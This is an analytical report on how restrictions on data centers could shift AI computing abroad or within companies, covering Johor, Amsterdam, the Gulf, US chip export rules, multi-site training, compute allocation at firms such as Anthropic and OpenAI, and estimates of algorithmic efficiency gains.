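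Johor therefore grew enough to replace roughly everything Singapore lost, but this does not prove that leakage was close to 100%. Many people in the industry credit the pause for Johor's growth. White & Case's *What is propelling Malaysia's data centre boom?* argues that it redirected large cloud companies' expansion plans, and AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026) puts Johor's gain from it at $35 billion. But Johor also had cheaper land and power, and demand for AI computing rose everywhere. Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips there that US rules did not let them import.

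Singapore's pause on new data centers is probably a better explanation for why developers first chose Johor than for Johor's recent boom. Knight Frank expects Johor to add more than 430 MW a year until 2027, almost three times what Singapore added annually before the pause. But Singapore might also have grown faster during the AI boom if it had allowed more construction, so its earlier growth is not a reliable measure of how much capacity it lost.

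The move also took time, and Johor still had only 10 MW at least a year after the pause began. Batam, an Indonesian island south of Singapore, also attracted some projects, according to The Star's *Singapore unlikely to draw large data centre investments* (2024). Oracle opened a cloud region there, but most of the growth has been in Johor.

Johor has since adopted its own limits, vetting projects more strictly from 2024 and banning the two most water-intensive types of data center in late 2025. Malaysia's first protests against data centers took place in 2026. By November, the state had approved 21 million litres of treated water a day for data centers, compared with the 73 million developers initially requested, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Only 21mil litres per day of treated water approved for data centres* (2026).

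The national government is also becoming stricter. It will charge data centers for power they reserve but don't use (The Star, *Data centres must pay for unused power allocations, says Johari*, 2026). On December 1, it promised to vet new projects more closely to protect the country's energy supply and household prices (Astro Awani, *Kerajaan perketat penilaian kemasukan pusat data baharu*, 2026). An analyst at the property firm Savills told AsiaOne that interest was already growing in Thailand. Knight Frank expects Bangkok's capacity to more than triple between 2025 and 2027, though only to about 400 MW.

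### Amsterdam's limits

In July 2019, Amsterdam and neighboring Haarlemmermeer stopped new data centers without warning, mainly to save space. The halt lasted about a year and covered only part of the Amsterdam region. But a local operator says in DCD's *The ongoing impact of Amsterdam's data center moratorium* that many foreign companies thought the whole area had closed.

Later restrictions have lasted longer. The Netherlands now bans data centers with at least 70 MW of IT capacity or a site larger than 10 hectares in most of the country. CMS's *Netherlands prohibits creating hyperscale data centres until national guidelines are passed* lists two exempt areas, one in the northern province of Groningen and one north of Amsterdam. Amsterdam itself will not consider new applications until 2035 because its grid is full, according to Computer Weekly's *Dutch datacentre growth stalls while hydrogen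 remains untapped*.

As in Ireland, projects already under way continued. Amsterdam added 51 MW in 2020, according to the Dutch Data Center Association's *Two years after the Amsterdam moratorium* (2021), and 62 MW in 2023. Amsterdam added nothing in the year to early 2025, while London, Frankfurt, Paris and Amsterdam together grew by 7.2%, according to CBRE. Amsterdam should add 54 MW in 2026, about 2.5% of Europe's new supply.

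Some of the demand moved within the Netherlands. In the second quarter of 2026, customers took more than five times as much capacity in Groningen as in Amsterdam. Cushman & Wakefield (2026) attributes Groningen's appeal to space, better access to power and often shorter development times. The government is also investing €200 million in AI there. But not every project necessarily moved to another Dutch site. Meta abandoned a 200 MW campus east of Amsterdam in 2022 after the Dutch Senate opposed it. Because Meta plans across several continents, it could have put that capacity anywhere.

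The Dutch industry association says international demand, especially for large blocks of space, fell sharply after the moratorium and moved elsewhere in Europe. The association has campaigned against restrictions, so it has a reason to emphasize the damage. But the pattern makes sense, because customers who need large blocks of space usually depend less on Amsterdam's internet connections than those who rent a few cabinets.

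European capacity totals are too large to show how much data center growth moved away from Amsterdam after the halt. Amsterdam's market grew by 10 to 15% a year before the halt, which would be about 60 to 90 MW a year at its current size. Europe added about 2,100 MW a year between 2023 and 2025, based on capacity figures in Enlit World's *Europe's data centres industry on brink of unprecedented expansion*. If all of Amsterdam's usual growth had moved elsewhere in Europe, it would have made up only about 4% of the capacity Europe added each year.

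### Where frontier developers could build abroad

A company that wants to move a frontier campus abroad needs hundreds of megawatts at one site, tens of billions of dollars and a host country that it and the US government trust. The table gives Knight Frank's figures for cities in some of the main destinations, with Dallas for comparison.

| Market | IT capacity in 2025 (MW) | 2027 forecast (MW) | Increase (MW) |
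|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi | 434 | 1,117 | 683 |
| Riyadh | 79 | 617 | 538 |
| Johor | 872 | 1,740 | 868 |
| Mumbai and Chennai | 773 | 1,145 | 372 |
| Toronto and Montreal | 802 | 1,044 | 242 |
| Dallas | 1,528 | 3,595 | 2,067 |

The seven foreign markets together are forecast to add 2.7 GW, only about 30% more than Dallas. All of Abu Dhabi's data centers combined should have less IT power in 2027 than Colossus 2 has now. The forecasts include ordinary cloud computing and may leave out campuses far from the listed cities, but they suggest that foreign sites could not quickly replace a large share of US growth.

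#### The Gulf

The Gulf offers the most power and capital for very large sites. Abu Dhabi is developing a 5 GW campus that will use nuclear, gas and solar power. The campus will include Stargate UAE, a 1 GW project that OpenAI and Oracle will operate, with the first 200 MW due in 2026. In Saudi Arabia, the state-owned company HUMAIN aims to have 1.9 GW of data center capacity by 2030 and 6.6 GW by 2034.

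Cheap energy, permissive rules and sovereign wealth funds help data center projects in the Middle East and North Africa move quickly. Companies have announced more than 14 GW of capacity in the region, but Knight Frank considers about 5 GW realistic by the end of the decade. At that rate, the region would take several years to build as much as the United States adds in a few months.

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East. The strikes also cut power and triggered fire suppression systems, which caused water damage. Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guard had attacked the facility in Bahrain because it supported US military and intelligence operations. A frontier campus would be an even more valuable target and hard to hide.

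Brookings drew on the attacks in an August 2026 paper, the first of a series funded by Google's philanthropic arm. It warns that reinforced buildings and air defenses are expensive and may not stop repeated attacks by cheap drones. An attacker can shut down a large site by destroying its transformers or cooling system without hitting any chips. The paper suggests deciding which kinds of computing are safe to put in each country. It does not estimate how likely such attacks are or conclude that companies should avoid the Gulf.

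#### The Nordic countries

The Nordic countries have cheap renewable power and are safer from attack than the Gulf. They are already attracting AI companies that would once have chosen a big European city. In the first nine months of 2025, 57% of the European capacity that AI chip-rental companies signed for was in the Nordic countries, according to Computer Weekly's *CBRE charts rise of neocloud providers within European colocation market*.

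In the first half of 2026, those companies signed contracts for 420 MW across Europe, almost five times as much as a year earlier but only about a third of the IT power at Colossus 2. Larger sites may follow. Nine campuses of at least 1 GW have been proposed in Europe, according to Euronext's *Europe AI data centres seek cheaper, quicker energy and land*. Only one is near a major city, and the others range from rural Spain to northern Sweden. These plans are at an early stage, and campuses for chip-rental companies can be harder to finance because such companies often have short credit histories.

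#### Canada and India

Canada is a politically stable neighbor of the United States and one of its closest allies. But Knight Frank expects Toronto and Montreal together to add only about 120 MW a year, so Canada's main data center markets are not yet growing fast enough to take many frontier projects. A remote campus with its own power could change this, as on-site generation has in Texas.

India has a large domestic market, which gives companies a reason to build there even without limits in the United States. Mumbai and Chennai will probably add about 190 MW of data center capacity a year. The largest plans are elsewhere in India. In October 2025, Google announced a $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam, on the east coast. Such projects should count as leakage only if the company would otherwise have built them in the United States.

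#### Malaysia

Malaysia approved about $30 billion of data center and cloud computing investment in the first nine months of 2026, based on figures in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026).

The amount of available power is harder to determine. Malaysia had approved 12.3 GW of electricity supply for data centers by August 2026 and expects them to need up to 8.39 GW by 2030 (The Star, *12.3GW energy capacity approved for data centres as of August, Parliament told*, 2026). But data centers were drawing only 1,374 MW of the 2,346 MW they had contracted (The Star, *Data centres using just 58.5% of contracted power, says Fadillah*, 2026). As in Texas and Ireland, the largest totals are a better guide to developers' ambitions than to computing in the near future.

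### Chip export rules

The United States can limit relocation by controlling where companies may send advanced chips. Its latest rule took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license to send these chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The rule also restores license requirements for several other groups of countries, including one with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

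In the five newly added countries, the rule exempts shipments to qualifying companies with US headquarters, but exporters must report them. Microsoft could therefore still equip a data center in Johor without a license, while a Malaysian or Chinese operator could not. This part of the rule has no equivalent exemption for the Gulf, so projects there depend more on US government approval.

A separate requirement covers remote access to advanced chips. Previously, a Chinese company could legally use these chips in some foreign data centers without importing them. BIS (2026), the US agency responsible for export controls, says the new rule aims to stop this workaround. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that a data center anywhere in the world will provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries.

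The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, or about 1 MW of IT power, which is far too little for frontier training. Operators must count the computing at linked sites together, so they can't avoid the rule by splitting a customer's chips between buildings. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a license.

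The rule has made projects with Chinese customers riskier to finance. An anonymous former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". This is one person's estimate, and many Malaysian data centers serve other customers, but it suggests that export controls could reduce Johor's growth more than its water limits have.

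The rule is a much weaker barrier for American companies, at least in Southeast Asia. It would slow leakage from a US data center limit only if the US government removed the exemption for US companies or refused licenses in the Gulf. Congress could also restrict exports in a law limiting data centers at home, and a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders includes an export clause.

### Other barriers to moving abroad

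A company that trains a model abroad also has to protect the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. The November rule removed a separate export classification for model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025, which eliminated one legal obstacle to sending them overseas. The weights can still be stolen, and Brookings warns about hackers, insiders and foreign intelligence services.

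A host government, even a close US ally, may also be able to use local law to demand data or order changes to how a site operates. It could use the campus as leverage in a diplomatic dispute. A company could reduce these risks by keeping its most advanced models at home and serving older ones from abroad, which would still free some domestic computing for frontier work.

Moving abroad does not solve equipment shortages, because developers in every country compete for many of the same transformers, turbines and chips. A company that has not yet ordered equipment may face the same queue in another country. According to AsiaOne, the property firm JLL estimates that 57% of data center projects worldwide were at least three months late in 2025, partly because of equipment, grid connections and local opposition. A company that has already bought its equipment may be able to ship it to a new site,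 though power equipment has to suit the local grid.

Chips are easier to redirect than buildings or power plants. If the worldwide supply of chips is the main limit and other sites have spare power, blocking one data center may change where companies install chips without reducing how many they use. If power is short everywhere, companies may have to wait to install the displaced chips. Leakage, the shift of blocked projects to other places, can therefore fall even if companies are still willing to move, because every good site is already taken.

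### China's power and chips

China is not a realistic destination for blocked American projects, even though it generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. Export controls restrict sending AI chips there, and US companies would be taking their most valuable models to their country's main rival. Chinese AI companies have enough power but too few chips, and have gone to places like Johor to get access to more.

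Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia shows how much the shortage of advanced chips matters. Based on Epoch AI's estimates, Huawei would need about 18 times as many of the site's chips to match Colossus 2. Running them would take 3.1 GW of IT power, compared with 1.25 GW at Colossus 2. China could probably supply the extra electricity more easily than Huawei could produce the chips.

The new remote-access rule may move some Chinese demand from Southeast Asia back to China, but the advanced chips would not move with it. Chinese developers could respond by using more domestic chips, finding other foreign suppliers or smuggling restricted hardware. On November 24, the US government blacklisted the Singapore-based company Megaspeed and six related entities because they might divert advanced chips to unauthorized users.

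### Data centers in orbit

Orbital data centers would avoid zoning, water shortages and grid queues, but they are still experimental and not yet an alternative for a company that loses a gigawatt site on the ground. In November 2025, the startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single Nvidia H100. Google plans to launch two prototype satellites with its own AI chips by early 2027. Solar panels can produce power almost continuously in some orbits, but there is no air or water to carry away heat, so satellites have to radiate it into space. By a rough calculation, 1 GW of computing would need about 3 square kilometers of solar panels and nearly 1 square kilometer of radiators. Companies would also have to launch this equipment, protect the chips from radiation and replace those that fail.

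## Dividing existing computing power differently

A developer that can't open another large site can try to get more out of the chips it already has. It can link several smaller sites to train one model together, or move chips from serving users to training and experiments. Linking sites costs little compared with building them, but moving chips away from users gives up revenue.

### Training one model at several sites

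In each training step, the chips process a batch of text and calculate gradients, which are used to adjust each of the model's parameters (weights). To spread the work, the developer puts a full copy of the model at every site and gives each site part of the batch. The sites then exchange their gradients, combine them and make the same update, so the copies stay identical. The developer can send the text in advance, so gradients make up nearly all of the traffic during training.

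The gradients are about as large as the model. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (October 2025), a 10-gigabit business internet connection could send the gradients for a model of 560 million parameters in just under a second. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth has 2 trillion parameters, so a large developer needs its own optical fiber between sites.

Epoch AI designed a 10 GW training run to test whether this could work at a much larger scale. The design connects 23 data centers in the eastern United States with a 4,800 km fiber network and places each one near a gas plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. Together they would train a 72-trillion-parameter model in 100 days using 5 × 10^28 FLOP, about 100 times as much computing as the largest run at the time.

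The run needs about 1.8 million updates, or one every 4.8 seconds. Fewer, larger batches would leave more time between updates, but beyond a certain size they add little to what the model learns. Epoch AI allows 5% of the processing time, about a quarter of a second, for each exchange:

exchange time = gradient size ÷ bandwidth + travel time.

At 16 bits per parameter, the gradients come to about 1.15 petabits (1.15 million gigabits). A link that carries 6 petabits per second would send them in 0.19 seconds, and the signal needs another 0.024 seconds to travel around the network. Each exchange therefore takes about 0.22 seconds. Even if the chips sat idle during every exchange, the 100-day run would take at most five days longer.

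Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a major transatlantic cable. But the fiber would cost about $290 million and the switches $120 million, together less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

Sites can also exchange data less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. In tests on small models, exchanging once every 500 steps worked about as well as exchanging after every step. If the sites in the 10 GW design exchanged once every 100 steps, they could stay within the same 5% limit with about 50 terabits per second, a quarter of MAREA's capacity. However, the copies diverge between exchanges, which can make the final model worse, and results from small models may not hold for one this large.

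Demonstrations so far have been much smaller than the 10 GW design. In May 2025, Nvidia tested the approach on a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several data center buildings that were close together, probably the largest disclosed run of this kind by a company. Volunteers and small companies have also trained models over the ordinary internet. One such model, Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, has 10 billion parameters and took roughly 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is tiny by frontier standards. Microsoft and Google are preparing for much larger runs by building linked gigawatt-scale data centers, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

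Linking sites makes it easier to find power, because many places can supply 400 MW but almost none can supply 10 GW. Utilities may also prefer smaller customers, which they could replace more easily if an AI company went bankrupt. But the 23 sites would still need 10 GW of electricity in total, along with chips, grid connections and local approvals. Each site would far exceed the 25 MW limit that several Ohio cities adopted in November 2026. The fiber would need permits in many states, and each extra link could fail and interrupt the run.

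Epoch AI therefore expects companies to prefer single campuses and to spread training runs across distant sites mainly when the runs need more than 10 GW. It concludes that power is unlikely to slow AI scaling much. The design supports the narrower conclusion that limiting the size of any one site would not stop large training runs. A limit on total capacity would still reduce the computing power available for them.

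### Moving chips from users to research

Most chips that serve users can also run training and experiments, so a developer could shift chips to that work when computing is scarce. The possible gain depends on how the developer already divides its computing.

OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI compares spending instead of computing for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) gives a more recent split for Anthropic. Research in the table includes training and experiments.

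| Company | Period | Share for research | Share for serving users |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2025 | About 50% | About 50% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | 60% | 40% |
| Anthropic | January to June 2026 | More than half | Less than a third |
| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | 79% | 21% |
| Z.ai | January to June 2025 | 95% | 5% |

The 2025 figures for Anthropic are uncertain because they come from news reports about the company's finances near the end of the year. Spending is also an imperfect measure of computing, since a company may pay different prices for different chips. But all these developers already used about half or more of their computing for research, which limits how much they could gain by moving chips from serving users to research.

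Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of the cost. In the first half of 2026, the company had $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). If less than a third of that spending went to serving customers, each dollar spent serving them brought in more than $5 of revenue.

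If Anthropic used one-third of its computing power for customers and two-thirds for research, moving half of the customers' share to research would increase research computing by 25%. If revenue fell in proportion, the company would lose about $8 billion in six months, almost as much as its whole computing bill.

The gain in research speed would probably be smaller than 25%, because computing is only one of the things research needs. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

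(research labor)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45.

With the same amount of labor, 25% more computing power would speed up progress by about 10%. This estimate relies on assumed exponents, but it suggests that taking chips from paying customers is an expensive way to speed up research.

The actual loss of revenue could be smaller, since a company would cut its least valuable services first. It could limit free accounts, answer more slowly or steer users toward smaller models. OpenAI serves around a billion people, which gives it more room to do this than a company that sells mainly to businesses.

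Some chips are harder to shift to research. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Anthropic's models through their own cloud services, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that a developer may not control this computing power well enough to use it for research. These services accounted for roughly 10% of Anthropic's computing power in 2025.

Anthropic needed more computing in 2026, and in the third quarter it bought $5.0 billion of it under short-term contracts, about half of its total, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. These contracts cost significantly more than multi-year contracts for similar capacity. Computing costs equaled 58% of Anthropic's revenue that quarter, up from 48% in the previous one.

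Leading developers can take computing power from other companies. Epoch AI's central estimates imply that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI together had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents for frontier AI at the end of 2025, or about 30% of the AI computing power manufacturers had sold worldwide. SpaceX already rents some of its computing power to Anthropic and Google. If data centers became scarce, the richest developers could outbid cloud customers and smaller AI companies for existing chips, at least until long-term contracts or rising prices limited how much they could get.

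A government that wanted to slow AI research could try to shift chips from research to other uses. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that developers move computing power from research on more capable models to safety research and serving customers, with independent auditors checking the split. They roughly estimate that capping the share for research on more capable models at 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid progress driven by AI's own research, by a year. Limits on data centers don't control this split, and a company with fewer chips might give a larger share of them to research.

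### One training run and the whole fleet

Training most current Claude models took little computing power compared with what the largest data centers can supply. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP each. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, so his figure is much better evidence than outside estimates, which have usually been too high. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, his colleague Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results.

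The 1 GW site in the earlier example could do about 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP is about 4% of that, so it would take the whole site about four days, or about 40 MW of IT power for 100 days. A developer would not need to link distant sites for it.

Kaplan's figure covers most of the models but not necessarily the largest. Vladimir Nesov, an outsider who commented on backslashN's post, thinks Anthropic's biggest models may have used more. He guesses that a larger model, planned for 2027, could take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, more than 60% of what the 1 GW site could compute in 100 days. If he is right, a single run could soon be large enough for the size of a site to matter again.

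Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That fleet could do about 4.1 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, under the same assumptions about chip speed and utilization as in the 1 GW example. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would use only 2.4% of that. But Anthropic used more than half of its computing for research, so most of that research computing must have gone to something other than training any one released model.

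Much of the existing computing power goes to experiments. Some improvements that work in a small model fail in a larger one, so researchers have to test promising ideas at increasing scale. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much computing went into developing 36 improvements used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among the improvements that needed significant resources, the computing required doubled each year. But Barnett concluded that caps on computing alone were unlikely to slow such innovation dramatically, since researchers had developed many of the improvements with modest resources.

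Reinforcement learning also needs a lot of computing power because the model has to attempt each task many times. The computing total for a released model includes its own reinforcement learning, but not the experiments researchers ran to choose the tasks and methods. AI agents that do research add to the demand and accounted for about 12% of Anthropic's research computing in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

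Anthropic's spending also suggests that total computing still matters. The company spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and had reached an annual rate of almost $40 billion by the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A company that needed computing mainly for runs of 10^26 FLOP would have little reason to spend so much. Some of the increase goes to serving customers, but most of the computing still went to research in early 2026.

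### What a shortage would cut first

A developer facing a shortage would usually still add computing power, but more slowly. OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, so the company could have lost a large planned site and still ended the year with more chips than it started with. The shortage would first hold back uses that were about to expand.

Companies would probably first cut free and low-priced services and the experiments their researchers consider least promising. Which of these a company cuts more deeply depends on how it pays for its computing. OpenAI and Anthropic need revenue and investors' money to meet their contracts, so they have strong reasons to protect service for paying customers. Google and Meta can fund research from their advertising businesses, so they could afford to give up more AI revenue.

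Developers would protect the final training of their next model for longer, because it uses little computing power compared with the rest of their work and they need new models to compete. Canceling a run of 10^26 FLOP would save too little computing power to solve a serious shortage. For a fleet the size of Anthropic's at the end of 2025, losing 10% of capacity for 100 days would remove about four times as much computing as that run needs.

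Much larger runs would be harder to protect. A run of 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP would occupy more than a third of the same fleet for 100 days, so a company short of chips might postpone it, shrink it or spread it over a longer period.

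## Efficiency gains when power is scarce

A developer that can't get more electricity can still get more computing from each megawatt and more capability from the same amount of computing. Both kinds of efficiency have improved quickly for years. Limits on data centers would slow AI less if scarcity sped up these improvements, but more if the improvements depend on a growing supply of computing.

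### How scarcity directs research

Economists call the first possibility induced innovation. When one input becomes expensive relative to others, inventors gain more from finding ways to use less of it, so research shifts toward saving that input. The economist John Hicks wrote in 1932 that a change in relative prices is "itself a spur to invention". *Fueling the innovative process* quotes him and tests the idea on US patents for car technology from 1980 to 1999.

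Much of the evidence comes from energy, where prices have varied widely. Popp's *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* used US patents from 1970 to 1994 and found that higher energy prices and a better base of existing knowledge both led to more energy-saving inventions. ITIF's *What do we know about environmental innovation* (2019) cites a finding that a 10% rise in fuel prices increased innovation in clean technologies by 10% and reduced it in dirty ones by 6%. Such studies often count patents, which only roughly indicate how much energy the inventions save.

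When power is scarce, efficiency research may displace other research. Newell and colleagues (1999) studied air conditioners in the Sears catalog and found that energy prices changed the direction of innovation for many products but not its overall rate. Dugoua and Gerarden, in *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition*, found that when natural gas prices rose, most of the extra clean-electricity inventions came from people already in the field. AI companies and chip designers already employ many efficiency specialists, so they could probably respond quickly to a power shortage.

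### Cheap electricity in limited supply

At $100 per MWh, electricity makes up only about 16% of a large AI site's yearly costs. A 10% rise in electricity prices would add less than 2% to those costs, which is a weak reason to redirect research.

A cap on the amount of electricity creates a much stronger incentive to save power, because a company then values extra power by what it could earn with it. At the price Microsoft agreed to pay Nebius, a 1 GW site has about $3.5 billion a year left after paying for chips, buildings and electricity, or about $400 for each MWh it uses. The company could therefore pay up to $500 per MWh before financing and staff costs, five times the assumed price of $100. The patent studies can't predict how companies would respond to such a large gap, but they suggest that companies would work harder to save power.

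Under a power cap, companies would probably put most of their extra effort into cooling and chips that use less power. The cap would have less effect on the incentive to improve algorithms, which was already strong because a training method that halves the computing needed also halves the number of chips, and chips cost far more than the electricity.

### How much each source of efficiency adds

The energy efficiency of AI chips has risen by about 40% a year (Epoch AI, *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, 2024). If this continues, a company that replaces its chips could run about 5.4 times as much computing on the same power after five years.

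The chips have also become faster, by 36% a year for 16-bit arithmetic according to Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*. Rahman attributes the gain to denser chips and designs specialized for AI. Using shorter number formats, such as 8-bit instead of 16-bit, makes them faster still, but developers can't keep halving the length without losing too much precision.

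Better cooling offers a one-time gain. A site that cut its PUE from 1.4 to 1.1 could run 27% more computing equipment on the same connection, but a site already at 1.1 could gain at most 10%. Other parts of the building also offer savings, because GPUs use only about 40% of an AI data center's power, according to Epoch AI.

Developers can also design models that need less computing, such as a "mixture of experts", in which only part of the model runs for each word. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate that this design doubles training efficiency. The table compares these gains with the central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) for training methods and data.

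| Source | Approximate gain | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.4 times a year | Requires buying new chips |
| Shorter number formats | Up to 2 times per halving | Few halvings left, and some overlap with chip gains |
| Cooling, from a PUE of 1.4 to 1.1 | 1.27 times, once | Many large sites are already close to 1.1 or 1.2 |
| Mixture of experts | 2 times, once | Overlaps with the last row |
| Training methods and data | 6 times a year | Estimates run from 1 to 50 |

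If the central estimates held, a company with a fixed power supply could increase its effective compute about eightfold each year by keeping its chips up to date and improving its methods. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the last row.

Serving users has become more efficient too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while the chips' computing capacity grew only 2.6 times.

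### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

Researchers usually define algorithmic progress as the fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Despite the name, most estimates also include gains from better training data.

Ho and colleagues first put models on a common scale. They took 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks and assumed that

score = σ(slope × (model capability − benchmark difficulty)),

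where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%. No single benchmark can compare a 2023 model with a 2025 one if the first scores near zero or the second near 100%. But many models have taken several of the tests, and these overlaps connect the easy benchmarks to the hard ones.

The researchers then related capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b.

Here k is the gain from more computing, and b is the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family, since Meta used the same methods throughout each generation. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models from all companies, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of

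e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

The result depends heavily on k, which comes from just 12 models. The Llama 2 models imply a factor of 4 and the Llama 3.1 models a factor of 20. Ho and colleagues get a range of 1 to 50 when they include the statistical uncertainty in each estimate. They also assume that better methods help small and large training runs equally, which may be wrong.

Frontier capabilities rose by 0.55 units a year on this scale, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If training compute had stayed constant, better methods and data would still have added about 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5), slightly more than half of the actual gain.

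Other estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* holds data and model size constant. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at the cheapest models to reach each level of capability, so it measures how quickly others can catch up. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives Anson Ho's best guess for all training, including the later stages that most studies leave out.

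| Estimate | Annual reduction in training compute for the same capability |
|---|---|
| Gundlach, fixed data and model size | 1.6 times |
| Amodei, 2025 | About 4 times |
| Ho and colleagues, leading models | 6 times (1 to 50) |
| Epoch AI, all training | 10 times (2 to 50) |
| MIRI, catching up | 16 to 60 times |

Better algorithms alone seem unlikely to explain the higher figures. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, came out in December 2024, almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2. A tenfold gain each year would make it about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, but the two models have broadly similar designs. Beren (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better data explains most of the improvement, and notes that the data companies Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of around $1 billion. A company short of power could still pay experts to write and check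 training data, although generating data with AI models would use some of its computing capacity.

### Kaplan on algorithms and training runs

Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent growth in model capabilities, in the same December 2026 post that disclosed how little computing most Claude training runs took. He expects that a developer could stay at the frontier with no single training run above 10^26 FLOP, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of his post.

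Anthropic's data partly support this. Three Claude Sonnet models released between June 2024 and February 2025 were equally good at predicting text after pretraining, the first stage of training, but their scores on the company's capability index rose from 130 to 140.5. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-5 also used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on the later stages of training for a smaller model.

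Kaplan can see data that outsiders can't, but 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) points out that Anthropic has not published how much each new method contributed. He still calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A limit on data centers would reduce the computing available for all three, even if there were still plenty for the final training run.

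### DeepSeek and the shortage of chips

Scarce power can't have caused most of these gains. Chips and algorithms were already improving quickly when AI data centers were small enough to power easily. Frontier capabilities began rising almost twice as fast in 2024, according to Ho and colleagues, but the largest sites were gaining power rapidly at the time. The arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, is a more likely explanation than scarce power.

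Chinese developers offer a better test, because US export controls have restricted their access to advanced chips since 2022. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips that Nvidia made to comply with the rules. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter for each token, a word or piece of a word. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

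6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The same formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which came out five months earlier. V3 therefore used less than a tenth as much computing and did better on most of the benchmarks DeepSeek reported.

Most of the saving came from V3's mixture-of-experts design. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. To work around the slow connections that the chip restrictions imposed on the H800, it reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication and limited how many servers could handle each token. Meta had unrestricted H100s, so it had less need for such measures.

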